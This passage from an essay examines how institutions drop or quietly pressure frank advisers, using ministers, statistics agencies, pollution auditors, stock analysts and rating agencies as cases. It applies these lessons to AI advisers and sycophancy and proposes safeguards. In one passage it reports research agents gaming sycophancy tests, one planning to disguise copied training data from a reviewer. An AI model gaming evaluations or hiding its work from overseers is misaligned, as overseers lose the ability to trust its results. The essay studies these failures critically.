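Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, demanded Nutt's resignation on October 30, 2009. He wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". He later told Parliament that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. The opposition's home affairs spokesman supported Johnson.

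The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which hosted the lecture, replied in its *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had spoken as a professor and had never claimed to speak for the council. It blamed the Home Office for any confusion. Johnson also conceded that his department had advance warning of the lecture and of an earlier academic paper, according to Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris' claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. That makes it harder to call the lecture an ambush, though it doesn't mean officials approved the lecture.

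Johnson said the dismissal did not reflect on the council's work, and the council survived. Two members resigned almost at once. Another, Polly Taylor, left later because she did not trust the government's use of the council's advice. She argued in *Drug adviser Dr Polly Taylor's full resignation letter from the ACMD* that Nutt had been dismissed for repeating what the council had already told ministers. If so, Johnson heard the same advice before and after the dismissal, but other chairmen learned that they could be dismissed for repeating such advice in public.

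Resignations in protest can also make a council more agreeable. The members who care most about its independence are the most likely to leave, and a minister can then fill their seats.

### Canada's Round Table

Prime Minister Brian Mulroney set up the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy in 1988. The government appointed its members, who included people from industry, environmentalists, academics and former officials. They repeatedly urged the government to put a price on carbon emissions. Stephen Harper's Conservative government opposed a carbon tax and had won the 2008 election against a Liberal leader who supported one.

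Harper's finance minister, Jim Flaherty, ended the Round Table's funding in the March 2012 budget. The government told Parliament that the panel had "served its purpose" because Canada had few sources of advice on the environment and the economy in 1988 but many by 2012. It added that it could better spend the panel's $5 million elsewhere (openparliament.ca, 2012).

John Baird, the foreign minister, gave a different reason in May. He asked why taxpayers should pay for "more than 10 reports promoting a carbon tax". He then said of the Round Table, "It should agree with Canadians. It should agree with the government," according to a press report on the blog democracyastray (2012). But Peter Kent, the minister responsible for the panel, seemed to distance himself from the remark, according to Maclean's' *National Roundtable on the Environment and the Economy*.

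David McLaughlin, the Round Table's president, disputed Baird's description of its work. A panel that favours a carbon price does not necessarily favour a carbon tax, because a government can also price carbon in other ways, such as making companies buy permits to pollute. Baird's colleagues also argued that nobody would miss the panel. One told Parliament that an opposition environment critic, when challenged on television, could not name a useful Round Table report on any other subject.

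solarcasa's *Canada* (2012) records that the panel again called for a national carbon price in October 2012, after it had lost its funding. The panel did not soften its advice to save itself. The threat of closure can make an adviser more cautious only while the adviser still hopes to avoid it.

### The US jobs figures

Leaders can find government statistics as unwelcome as policy advice. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. According to The Tribune's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner*, the revised figures showed the weakest three months of hiring since the pandemic recession of 2020.

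President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, about a year and a half into her four-year term. He called the figures "rigged" to make him look bad but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). He also accused the bureau of faking figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and promised a "much more competent and qualified" replacement (The Washington Times, 2025).

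The bureau's structure makes the accusation hard to believe. It belongs to the Labor Department but works without direction from it. Career economists and other researchers do most of the surveying and analysis, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* explains. The commissioner is the bureau's only presidential appointee, so to rig the figures she would have needed the help, or at least the silence, of many civil servants. J.D. Vance and Marco Rubio, who later joined Trump's administration, had voted to confirm her, according to Hussein and Olson's *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support* (2025).

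William Wiatrowski, a longtime official at the bureau, took over as acting commissioner. The first report under him was even less welcome, with only 22,000 new jobs in August, according to The Space Coast Rocket's *Trump Fired BLS Chief Over 'Rigged' Jobs Report* (2025), so the dismissal did not soften the next month's numbers. One report cannot show the longer-term effect, because a president who wants better figures may need time to replace more staff or change how they work. Even if nobody alters a number, businesses may start to doubt good news from the bureau, which would make honest figures less useful to the government too.

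### When leaders have good reason to dismiss an adviser

Because voters choose presidents and ministers but not their scientific advisers, a leader can reasonably want advisers she trusts. In Migrow and colleagues' theory, a like-minded adviser is sometimes the best choice. When Stever testified about the end of the White House science office, one congressman said that the president could "organize his White House any way he wants".

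Scientists also have no special authority over the value judgements in a policy. Nutt could estimate how often cannabis causes psychosis, but his expertise could not settle whether that risk justifies a prison sentence. When he compared the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding, Johnson called the comparison "a political rather than a scientific point". According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies, Johnson argued that few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse, while thousands were at risk from drugs. This is a fair objection to treating Nutt's figures as the only consideration, though it does not refute them.

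A president who expects his scientists to testify against him may also ask them less candid questions and stop showing them his plans. Garwin had written a confidential report on a project and then opposed it before Congress, so Nixon had some reason to be wary of him.

Congress was paying for the SST, and officials were misleading it. William Magruder, who ran the programme, told Congress there was no evidence that the aircraft was likely to cause significant environmental harm, although the administration's own review had already found the noise and the sonic boom intolerable. Without Garwin and a few others who knew the aircraft well, members would have had to rely on Magruder's account.

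The defence is strongest for Nixon and Johnson, whose advisers had openly attacked their policies. It hardly applies to McEntarfer's dismissal, since she urged no policy and it was her job to publish the figures. Baird was right that voters had rejected a carbon tax, but an election cannot show whether a carbon price would cut emissions cheaply. The government could have ruled out a carbon price and asked the Round Table how to cut emissions without one.

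### Britain's 2010 principles

After Nutt's dismissal, the British government wrote down what ministers and independent scientific advisers could expect of each other. In the first draft, in December 2009, it called on them to "work together to reach a shared position". According to Chemistry World, many scientists thought this inappropriate because an adviser who must reach the minister's position cannot also contradict it. The UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) records that the House of Commons science committee wanted the final version included in the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers.

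The final *Principles of scientific advice to government*, published on March 24, 2010, require the government to respect its advisers' academic freedom. Advisers in turn must respect the government's democratic mandate. The British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published* summarises the duties that bear most on unwelcome advice:

- Ministers must explain their decisions, particularly when they appear to go against the scientific advice.
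- A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice on an important matter will normally meet its chair before deciding.
- Advisers must make clear how confident they are and what they do not know.

The government dropped the "shared position" clause but kept one saying that neither side should act to undermine "mutual trust". Forty eminent scientists had asked it to remove that phrase because they found it too subjective, and two campaign groups warned that it exposed advisers to "arbitrary sanction". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the principles a "good framework", according to Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists*.

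The principles probably would not have saved Nutt. He could have appealed to academic freedom, since he gave his lecture as a professor. Johnson could have replied that he had lost confidence in Nutt, which is close to saying that they had lost their mutual trust. Corbyn (2010), in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, read the mutual trust clause as a condition for advisers to keep their jobs. The duty to meet the chair first would have applied to the decision on cannabis, but not to Nutt's dismissal.

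There is little evidence on whether the principles have changed how ministers behave. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a copy of them 13 years later, but this does not show that ministers follow them. Better evidence would be a record of how often ministers met committee chairs before rejecting their advice, and whether chairs who criticised a policy in public kept their posts.

The principles also apply only to independent advisers, not to civil servants or departments' own chief scientists, who have separate codes of conduct. Those scientists work for the government full-time, so they have more to lose by disagreeing with it.

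### Advisers who stay and keep quiet

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, kept his post during the SST dispute by changing what he said. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft that lacked commercial appeal and public acceptance. After Nixon decided to continue the programme, a senator asked the members of the official review committee whether they had changed their minds. Only DuBridge had, and he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems. "I am a soldier," he told a congressman who questioned him, and said he would support Nixon's decision.

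When Congress asked about the supersonic transport (SST), DuBridge gave it Nixon's view under his own name as a scientist. He may have thought that an adviser should publicly support a president's decision once it is made. Five months later, Nixon replaced him with Edward David, who also kept Garwin's report secret and campaigned for the SST.

Such changes of mind are usually harder to see. In June 2013, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union, tried to count related pressures. It hired the polling company Environics to send an online survey to 15,398 members who worked as scientists in 40 federal departments and agencies. *The Big Chill* (PIPSC, 2013) reports the results for the 4,069 who responded (26%).

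The survey included a question about how often others had wanted the scientists to omit or change technical information or their conclusions in a government document for non-scientific reasons.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Often | 6% |
| Sometimes | 18% |
| Rarely | 19% |
| Never | 32% |
| Not applicable | 25% |

The union's figure of 24% combines the answers "often" and "sometimes". It includes requests from companies, campaigners and other departments as well as from the scientists' own superiors. Counting only requests from managers and politically appointed staff, the figure was 19%. The survey did not establish how many scientists complied.

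Other answers suggest that many scientists were afraid to speak. If a department's decision could harm public health, safety or the environment, 86% did not think they could tell the public or the media without censure or retaliation. About 37% said managers or public relations staff had, in the past five years, prevented them from answering a question from the public or the media. One respondent wrote that even "mild concern" about a chosen plan could bring a harsh reaction.

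These figures may be too high, because PIPSC was campaigning against the government's treatment of scientists and members with a grievance had more reason to reply. The stated margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, covers only chance variation, not this bias. Even if none of the members who ignored the survey had received such requests often or sometimes, the share among all those invited would be about 6%, or nearly 1,000 scientists, instead of 24%.

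The survey also provides little evidence of whether the Harper government was unusual, because PIPSC had no comparable figures from earlier governments. The strongest claim, that half of respondents knew of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment, is especially hard to interpret because hundreds of scientists could have had the same few cases in mind. Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey* reports that the government responded by saying Canada led the G7 countries in supporting research at universities and colleges, which has little to do with what managers ask government scientists to delete.

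### Removal and silence in AI systems

Dismissing an adviser removes one voice and can also lead others to keep quiet. Suppose four of the ten engineers on a panel warn a minister that a dam is unsafe. If he dismisses one of the four, three of the remaining nine still warn him, so the share falls from 40% to 33%. If two of those three then decide to keep quiet, it falls to 11%. In the Price equation, the dismissal is selection, while the silence belongs to the second term because the engineers themselves have changed. In this example, the silence lowers the share about three times as much as the dismissal does.

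An institution can remove an AI system much as it removes a person, by switching it off or not renewing the contract. But a dismissal leads other advisers to censor themselves only if they see it and fear being next. If a ministry drops one model for predicting that a dam will fail, a second model from another company will give the same answers as before. The second model might react if people told it about the case, either by describing it in the model's instructions or, in the developer's case, by later training the model on news of it.

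But the second company's managers will probably hear about the lost contract. They can respond as DuBridge did, but by changing the model's advice instead of their own. Employees can also censor a frank model without altering it. An engineer who has watched a colleague suffer for bringing bad news may leave the model's warning out of her summary or stop asking the model about dams.

Removal may silence an AI system more completely than a person. Garwin took his case to Congress, and the Round Table published one last report, but a retired model cannot produce any output unless someone runs it. But a retired model is easier to bring back than a dismissed adviser. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, whereas Stever could persuade few of the old White House science staff to join him at the National Science Foundation.

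A developer's caution can also affect more people than a scientist's. When DuBridge changed his position, Congress lost his honest opinion about one aircraft. A developer that made its model more agreeable after losing a ministry's contract might sell that version to every other customer, including those who had never complained about bad news.

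## Auditors, analysts and rating agencies chosen by those they judge

When a minister dismisses one adviser, outsiders have to guess at the motive from a single case. Pollution auditors, stock analysts and credit rating agencies offer better evidence because they make thousands of judgements, which researchers can compare with a second pollution measurement, a company's actual earnings or a rival agency's opinion. In all three markets, the people who pay or promote them often gain from favourable judgements.

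A market in which clients choose their own judges can become lenient through selection, if clients drop the strict judges, or through adaptation, if strict judges soften their verdicts to keep clients. Adaptation is the human counterpart of training. The verdicts may look the same either way, but someone who wanted the truth could still hire a strict judge after selection, whereas after adaptation she would first have to give the judges a reason to be strict again.

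### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. Many of these factories choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and letting the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), and factories paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, auditors probably skipped some measurements.

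Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233 during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
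- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

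Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

The false reports were easiest to see for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who wanted only to please his client would have had no reason to overstate a clean plant's pollution, so auditors probably invented some figures just to avoid the work of measuring.

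Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings at plants under the old system were legal, but the auditors reported another 29% as legal. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of their particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The treatment plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and her co-authors capped the highest 1% of readings.

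The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than one in ten cases when a plant was only slightly over.

### Why the auditors became more honest

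The experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they argue that the reforms depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks his work, and an auditor chosen by the factory can still profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally does.

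There is some evidence on the other parts. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. After someone repeated one of their readings at a plant under the old system, auditors also seemed to report more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they realised that their readings there might be checked too. Neither comparison was random, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

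The evidence for adaptation is stronger. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Auditors in the treatment group were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal, and when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the gap was 18 points. The same firms were reporting more violations for factories that had not chosen them. If the new system had worked by attracting more honest firms, the gap should have been smaller in the within-firm comparison. The result also rules out the explanation that higher earnings alone made auditors honest, since firms with the extra income still favoured the factories that hired them.

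The experiment is weaker evidence about selection, because the researchers took the choice of auditor away from the treatment plants. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 17 auditors whom factories had hired under the old system. Some were accurate, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. The accurate auditors' survival suggests that factories did not simply drop every strict auditor. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy also received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few auditors this could be chance.

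Factories with accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers accounted for how much pollution earlier inspections had found. This is probably because the cleaner factories wanted an auditor the regulator trusted. The head of the regulator said his staff knew which auditors were good. Clients with good results to prove can therefore keep some strict judges in business, though most auditors in this market remained lenient.

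### Whether the Gujarat system can spread

The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, objected that a second layer of checks is too much work for weak state agencies. Committed research staff supervised the repeat readings in Gujarat, and an ordinary pollution board might not be able to do the same. The blogger also suggests that the regulator probably knew the old reports were unreliable but had little reason to act while the court was satisfied and the factories preferred things as they were.

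Duflo and her colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they called these figures "far from definitive". Even accurate figures would leave the blogger's objection unanswered, because a regulator has to find the staff and money for the checks, while most of the benefit goes to people who live near the factories.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025, its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules under which environmental auditors are to be assigned at random. But the ministry left fees and payment arrangements to later guidelines, so the rules don't settle whether a company will pay its own auditor. The rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among auditors' duties, which is hard to reconcile with random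 assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in authority and transparency that could damage the auditors' credibility.

### Stock analysts and promotion

Stock analysts work for brokerages and forecast companies' earnings. Investors use the forecasts, but the brokerage controls the analysts' careers, and it earns commissions when optimistic investors buy shares. It may also want business from the companies its analysts cover.

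Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They counted a move into the ten most prestigious brokerages as a promotion and a move out of them to a lesser one as a demotion. They measured accuracy by ranking each analyst against others who forecast the same companies' earnings, and optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was higher than the average of the others. They averaged both measures over three years and estimated how optimism affected promotions and demotions, holding accuracy fixed.

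| Analyst's record | Chance of promotion | Chance of demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | No clear difference |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth, accuracy held fixed | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic tenth, accuracy held fixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Accuracy clearly helped an analyst's career, although some critics of Wall Street had claimed otherwise. But of two equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic one had better prospects. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring selection for agreeable advice, although the optimism suited the brokerage and the companies, not necessarily the investors who relied on it. Brokerages also seem to have rewarded unusual optimism without punishing unusual pessimism, so a pessimistic analyst could keep her position but was less likely to advance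 than an optimistic one.

These moves were rare. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at lesser brokerages moved up and 7.8% of those at the top moved down. But the advantage of optimistic analysts can still add up over a career. If the rates stayed constant and nobody left the profession, an ordinary analyst would spend about 26% of her time at a top brokerage, while one who was always among the most optimistic would spend about 52%, without ever changing how she made forecasts.

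When an analyst covered more companies whose shares her own brokerage had helped to sell, her risk of demotion depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's risk of demotion by about 8 percentage points before 1996, but by less than 5 from 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik found weaker evidence that optimism mattered more during the boom.

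Optimism wasn't assigned to analysts at random, so something else could explain part of its effect on their careers. Hong and Kubik point out that writing a convincing optimistic report takes skill, which might help an analyst's career anyway. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts bias their forecasts to please company managers and get private information from them. They found the same pattern at brokerages with no investment banking business. So a brokerage might keep an agreeable analyst partly because her contacts are useful.

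The study also doesn't measure adaptation, because it relates analysts' past forecasts to their later jobs and doesn't test whether they changed their forecasts to get ahead. Analysts had reason to adapt. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even with accuracy held fixed. Inexperienced analysts also made fewer bold forecasts, and may have learned to stay close to the consensus whether or not it was optimistic.

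But a later study, *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, reports that analysts with consistent errors were less likely to be demoted and more likely to win awards, and that some deliberately forecast too low in order to keep their errors consistent. An investor can correct a forecast that is always five cents too low by adding five cents, but cannot correct one that is sometimes three cents too high and sometimes three cents too low, even though its errors are smaller. Consistency benefited analysts most where large institutional investors were more prominent, presumably because those investors were better at making such corrections. Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that chatbot users discount expected flattery in much the same way.

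### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's, its rival, had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this change, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

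On average, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers, its new customers, had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before, but correcting for that would not obviously explain why it raised ratings only for those bonds.

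This looks mainly like adaptation, because the same agency became more generous once issuers started paying it. Selection could also have contributed if companies that expected a poor grade from S&P did not buy one, since their bonds would then have dropped out of the comparison.

More recent studies have had similar results. Duflo and her co-authors describe a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

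But charging investors doesn't guarantee neutral ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want the extra income from risky bonds, and a good rating lets them hold less capital against them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's investment position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

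### How far the findings apply to AI advisers

A maker that wants its contracts renewed can adapt a language model for some customers and not for others, even though the model itself does not fear dismissal. Gujarat's audit firms were honest about one factory and lenient with another in the same season, and a software company could likewise instruct one customer's AI adviser to be blunter than another's. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that was frank with a regulator will be equally frank with the bank's loan officers.

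How closely an AI adviser resembles the Gujarat auditors depends on who chooses it and who reads its advice. Loan officers who choose a system that reports to the bank's risk department are in the same position as the factories. A manager who buys a system for her own use is more like an investor who pays for ratings. She has a stronger interest in the truth, but she may also hope for a particular answer, as Egan-Jones's customers apparently did.

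Selection could work much faster among AI systems than among analysts. An analyst covered about nine companies on average, so promoting an optimist changed only a small part of a brokerage's research. A bank that switches to a more optimistic model can, on the same day, change every loan report it produces.

Some kinds of advice are also harder to recheck. A second reviewer can quickly check whether a model's summary left out an adverse finding, much as the engineering colleges could sample the same chimney again. No reviewer can check a three-year default forecast that quickly. Even early results may not be enough if whoever chooses the adviser profits from optimism. Brokerages could easily check analysts' forecasts against companies' annual earnings, and they still promoted the optimists.

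## Safeguards for choosing and retiring AI advisers

A bank may not yet be able to tell which of its advisers was right, while a brokerage may know and still promote the optimist because it profits from doing so. The cases so far suggest six safeguards, none of which would solve both problems by itself.

### Letting someone else choose

If loan officers prefer gentle advice, the bank can have its risk department choose and pay for the AI adviser instead. Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat supports this idea. Auditors there wrongly passed far fewer readings once factories no longer chose or paid them, although the researchers changed other things at the same time.

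Taking the choice of adviser away from employees completely is hard, because they choose again every time they open a tool. A loan officer who dislikes the risk department's blunt adviser can paste the loan file into her own chatbot, or tell the official one to be more positive. The department would need to control the model's standing instructions as well as the contract, and require officers to attach the adviser's original report to each application.

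AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when the people who gain from a popular model also decide whether to release it. In Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies make 17 proposals. They want companies to separate safety decisions from revenue, publish how they approve releases and record who authorised each one. They also want executives' pay not to reward sycophantic design that keeps users at the expense of safety. They think companies are unlikely to adopt measures that could cost them money, so they also address the proposals to policymakers and enforcers.

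Letting someone else choose the adviser can introduce a different bias. A bank's risk department takes the blame for bad loans but not for good loans the bank never made, so it may prefer an adviser that is too pessimistic. In the US government, the White House chose for every agency and cut off Claude even at agencies that had no part in the Pentagon's dispute. Ideally, the person choosing would have no stake in the answer but know the work well enough to recognise good advice, though few people in an institution meet both conditions.

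### Scoring advisers on outcomes

An institution could instead renew advisers on their records. This addresses the problem of a committee that judges advice before it knows what happened, but it takes a lot of cases. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The number of resolved judgements the bank needs from each is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 229

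The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The second bracket measures how much luck affects the two scores, and the last bracket is the gap between them. A slightly different version of the formula gives 231, so 230 is a reasonable round number. If the weaker adviser were right 75% of the time, the bank would need about 860 judgements from each adviser.

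Two human advisers who each judged 50 loans a year would need more than four and a half years to judge 230 loans each. AI advisers can all judge the same loans, so the bank needs 230 loans in total instead of 460. It may need even fewer, because loans that both advisers get right or both get wrong don't help show which adviser is better. If the better adviser alone is right on 15% of loans and the worse one alone is right on 5%, about 120 loans are enough.

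The bank could also run both systems on thousands of old loans in a day. But a model's training data may include the outcomes of some of those loans, such as the collapse of a famous retailer. Private files on small borrowers are safer, provided the developer hasn't trained on them. Loans whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended are safer still, but models rarely stay in use long enough to build up such a record. Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, shows that Claude Opus 4.1 lasted one year, from August 2025 to August 2026, so it would be retired before any three-year loan it assessed came due.

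If 80% of borrowers repay, an adviser that always predicts repayment is right 80% of the time, even if it can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Asking for probabilities helps show whether it can. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), so lower is better. An adviser that gives every borrower an 80% chance of repaying scores 0.16. One that correctly gives half of them 95% and the other half 65% scores about 0.14. The two would look identical if the bank only counted right and wrong predictions, because both consider every borrower more likely to repay than default.

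The bank can't score loans it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have been repaid. It could make small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise turn down, and treat the losses as the price of that information.

A good record won't keep an adviser in use if whoever chooses it doesn't want accuracy. In Hong and Kubik's study, brokerages rewarded accurate analysts, but they also rewarded optimistic analysts who were no more accurate than their peers. Scoring therefore works best when whoever chooses the adviser has no reason to prefer good news.

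### Checking answers at random

Suppose an AI adviser writes 1,000 loan reports a year and leaves a serious problem out of 40 of them. A second analyst who reviews only the warnings may see none of the 40. If she instead reviews 100 reports chosen at random, she can expect to find about four and has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

Cheng and Reshidi's theory supports random checks, although in their model a company that faces such checks exaggerates instead of flattering.

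Officials will still want to check startling advice closely before they act on it. They could do that but base renewals only on the random checks, so that an adviser would gain nothing by avoiding startling answers. This would take discipline, because it is hard to ignore a known error.

The analyst can also ask an AI system the same question again without the loan officer's remark about liking the borrower, a check that is nearly impossible with people. If the estimated chance of default rises from 12% to 20%, the analyst knows the remark had lowered the estimate. She should repeat each version a few times, since many models' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

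Random checks are easy when an analyst can compare a summary with its source, but they help little with a forecast about the next three years. They also need competent staff, so gulzar05's doubt about whether weak agencies could repeat the Gujarat checks applies here.

### Testing for sycophancy before purchase or release

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, but its system cards for GPT-5.1 and several later models give no sycophancy scores. Georgetown Law proposes that companies commit to publishing such results before each release. It also recommends independent audits, ideally by government agencies, and research on whether long conversations and stored memories make sycophancy worse.

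Georgetown's earlier list of questions for companies, from August 2025, includes one on whether they have A/B tested sycophantic behaviour to measure its effect on growth, retention or paid subscriptions. Companies that have run such tests hold some of the best evidence on whether customers reward flattery.

A developer knows its own model best but has an interest in a test the model passes. A government can write a common test, but it may define bias to suit itself. A buyer can write questions based on its own work and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. Writing them takes time and expertise, so small institutions might share questions, at the risk that some leak.

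A buyer should use several different tests and keep at least one secret, so that developers can't easily game them. Some evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, in small open models through training. For each fault, the agents received scores on three to five public tests but were not told about another, hidden test. Improvements on several tests at once carried over to the hidden one, but training towards a single test did not produce a general improvement.

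Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of those, the agent built training data that copied a test's format. One agent planned to disguise such data from a reviewer, reasoning that "embedding a wrong belief inline is exactly what the sycophancy_eval does". None of the format-copying attempts reached the top three scores for the fault it targeted, but a monitor was reading the agents' code, and a buyer usually can't watch a developer that closely.

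A real improvement in test scores can fail to carry over to longer conversations. When the researchers accepted only unusual training methods, the best one for reducing sycophancy matched or beat the ordinary methods on the scored tests but did worse than they did in longer simulated conversations. An institution whose managers argue with their AI advisers for an hour therefore needs to test the advisers in long arguments.

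Many tests also miss a less obvious kind of agreement, in which the adviser accepts the user's framing of a question. For Forethought's *AI for decision advice*, a researcher put imagined high-stakes decisions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often analysed the question in detail without addressing whether it was the right one. A board that asks how to finance a merger may get excellent advice on bonds and shares but nothing on whether the merger makes sense. An adviser that responds this way could pass a test that only measures whether it gives way to false statements.

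### What better training can achieve

Training can reduce sycophancy, but it was the hardest fault for Chen and colleagues' agents to fix. After 221 attempts, their best method closed 26% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Nearly all the attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

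The sycophancy model had only about 2 billion parameters, though the method also helped a model twice as large. In a separate experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten faults together and closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that the released model closed. The 65% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was in sycophancy. Anthropic, where Kirchner works, acknowledged that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities the researchers didn't measure. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

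The four advisers from the Price equation example roughly illustrate what such training could do. On average, they soften 25% of adverse findings at the start and 35.1% after five rounds of renewals. If every developer cut its adviser's rate of softening by 26% once, and customers renewed as before, the average after five rounds would be 26.0%. Training would offset nearly all of the selection, but only for those five rounds. The comparison is only illustrative because a gap on a test is not a rate of softening.

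The developer must also release the improved model, the institution must buy it, and the staff must use it. If loan officers find the new version harsh and keep using the old one, the training does not change the advice they get.

### Reasons, notice and review before a retirement

A minister who wants to drop a frank AI adviser can often do so quietly. A rule could require her to give written reasons, wait for a set period and let an outside reviewer comment before she switches the system off. She would still make the final decision, but it would be harder to hide her motive. Under Britain's 2010 principles on scientific advice, ministers should similarly explain their reasons when they reject such advice.

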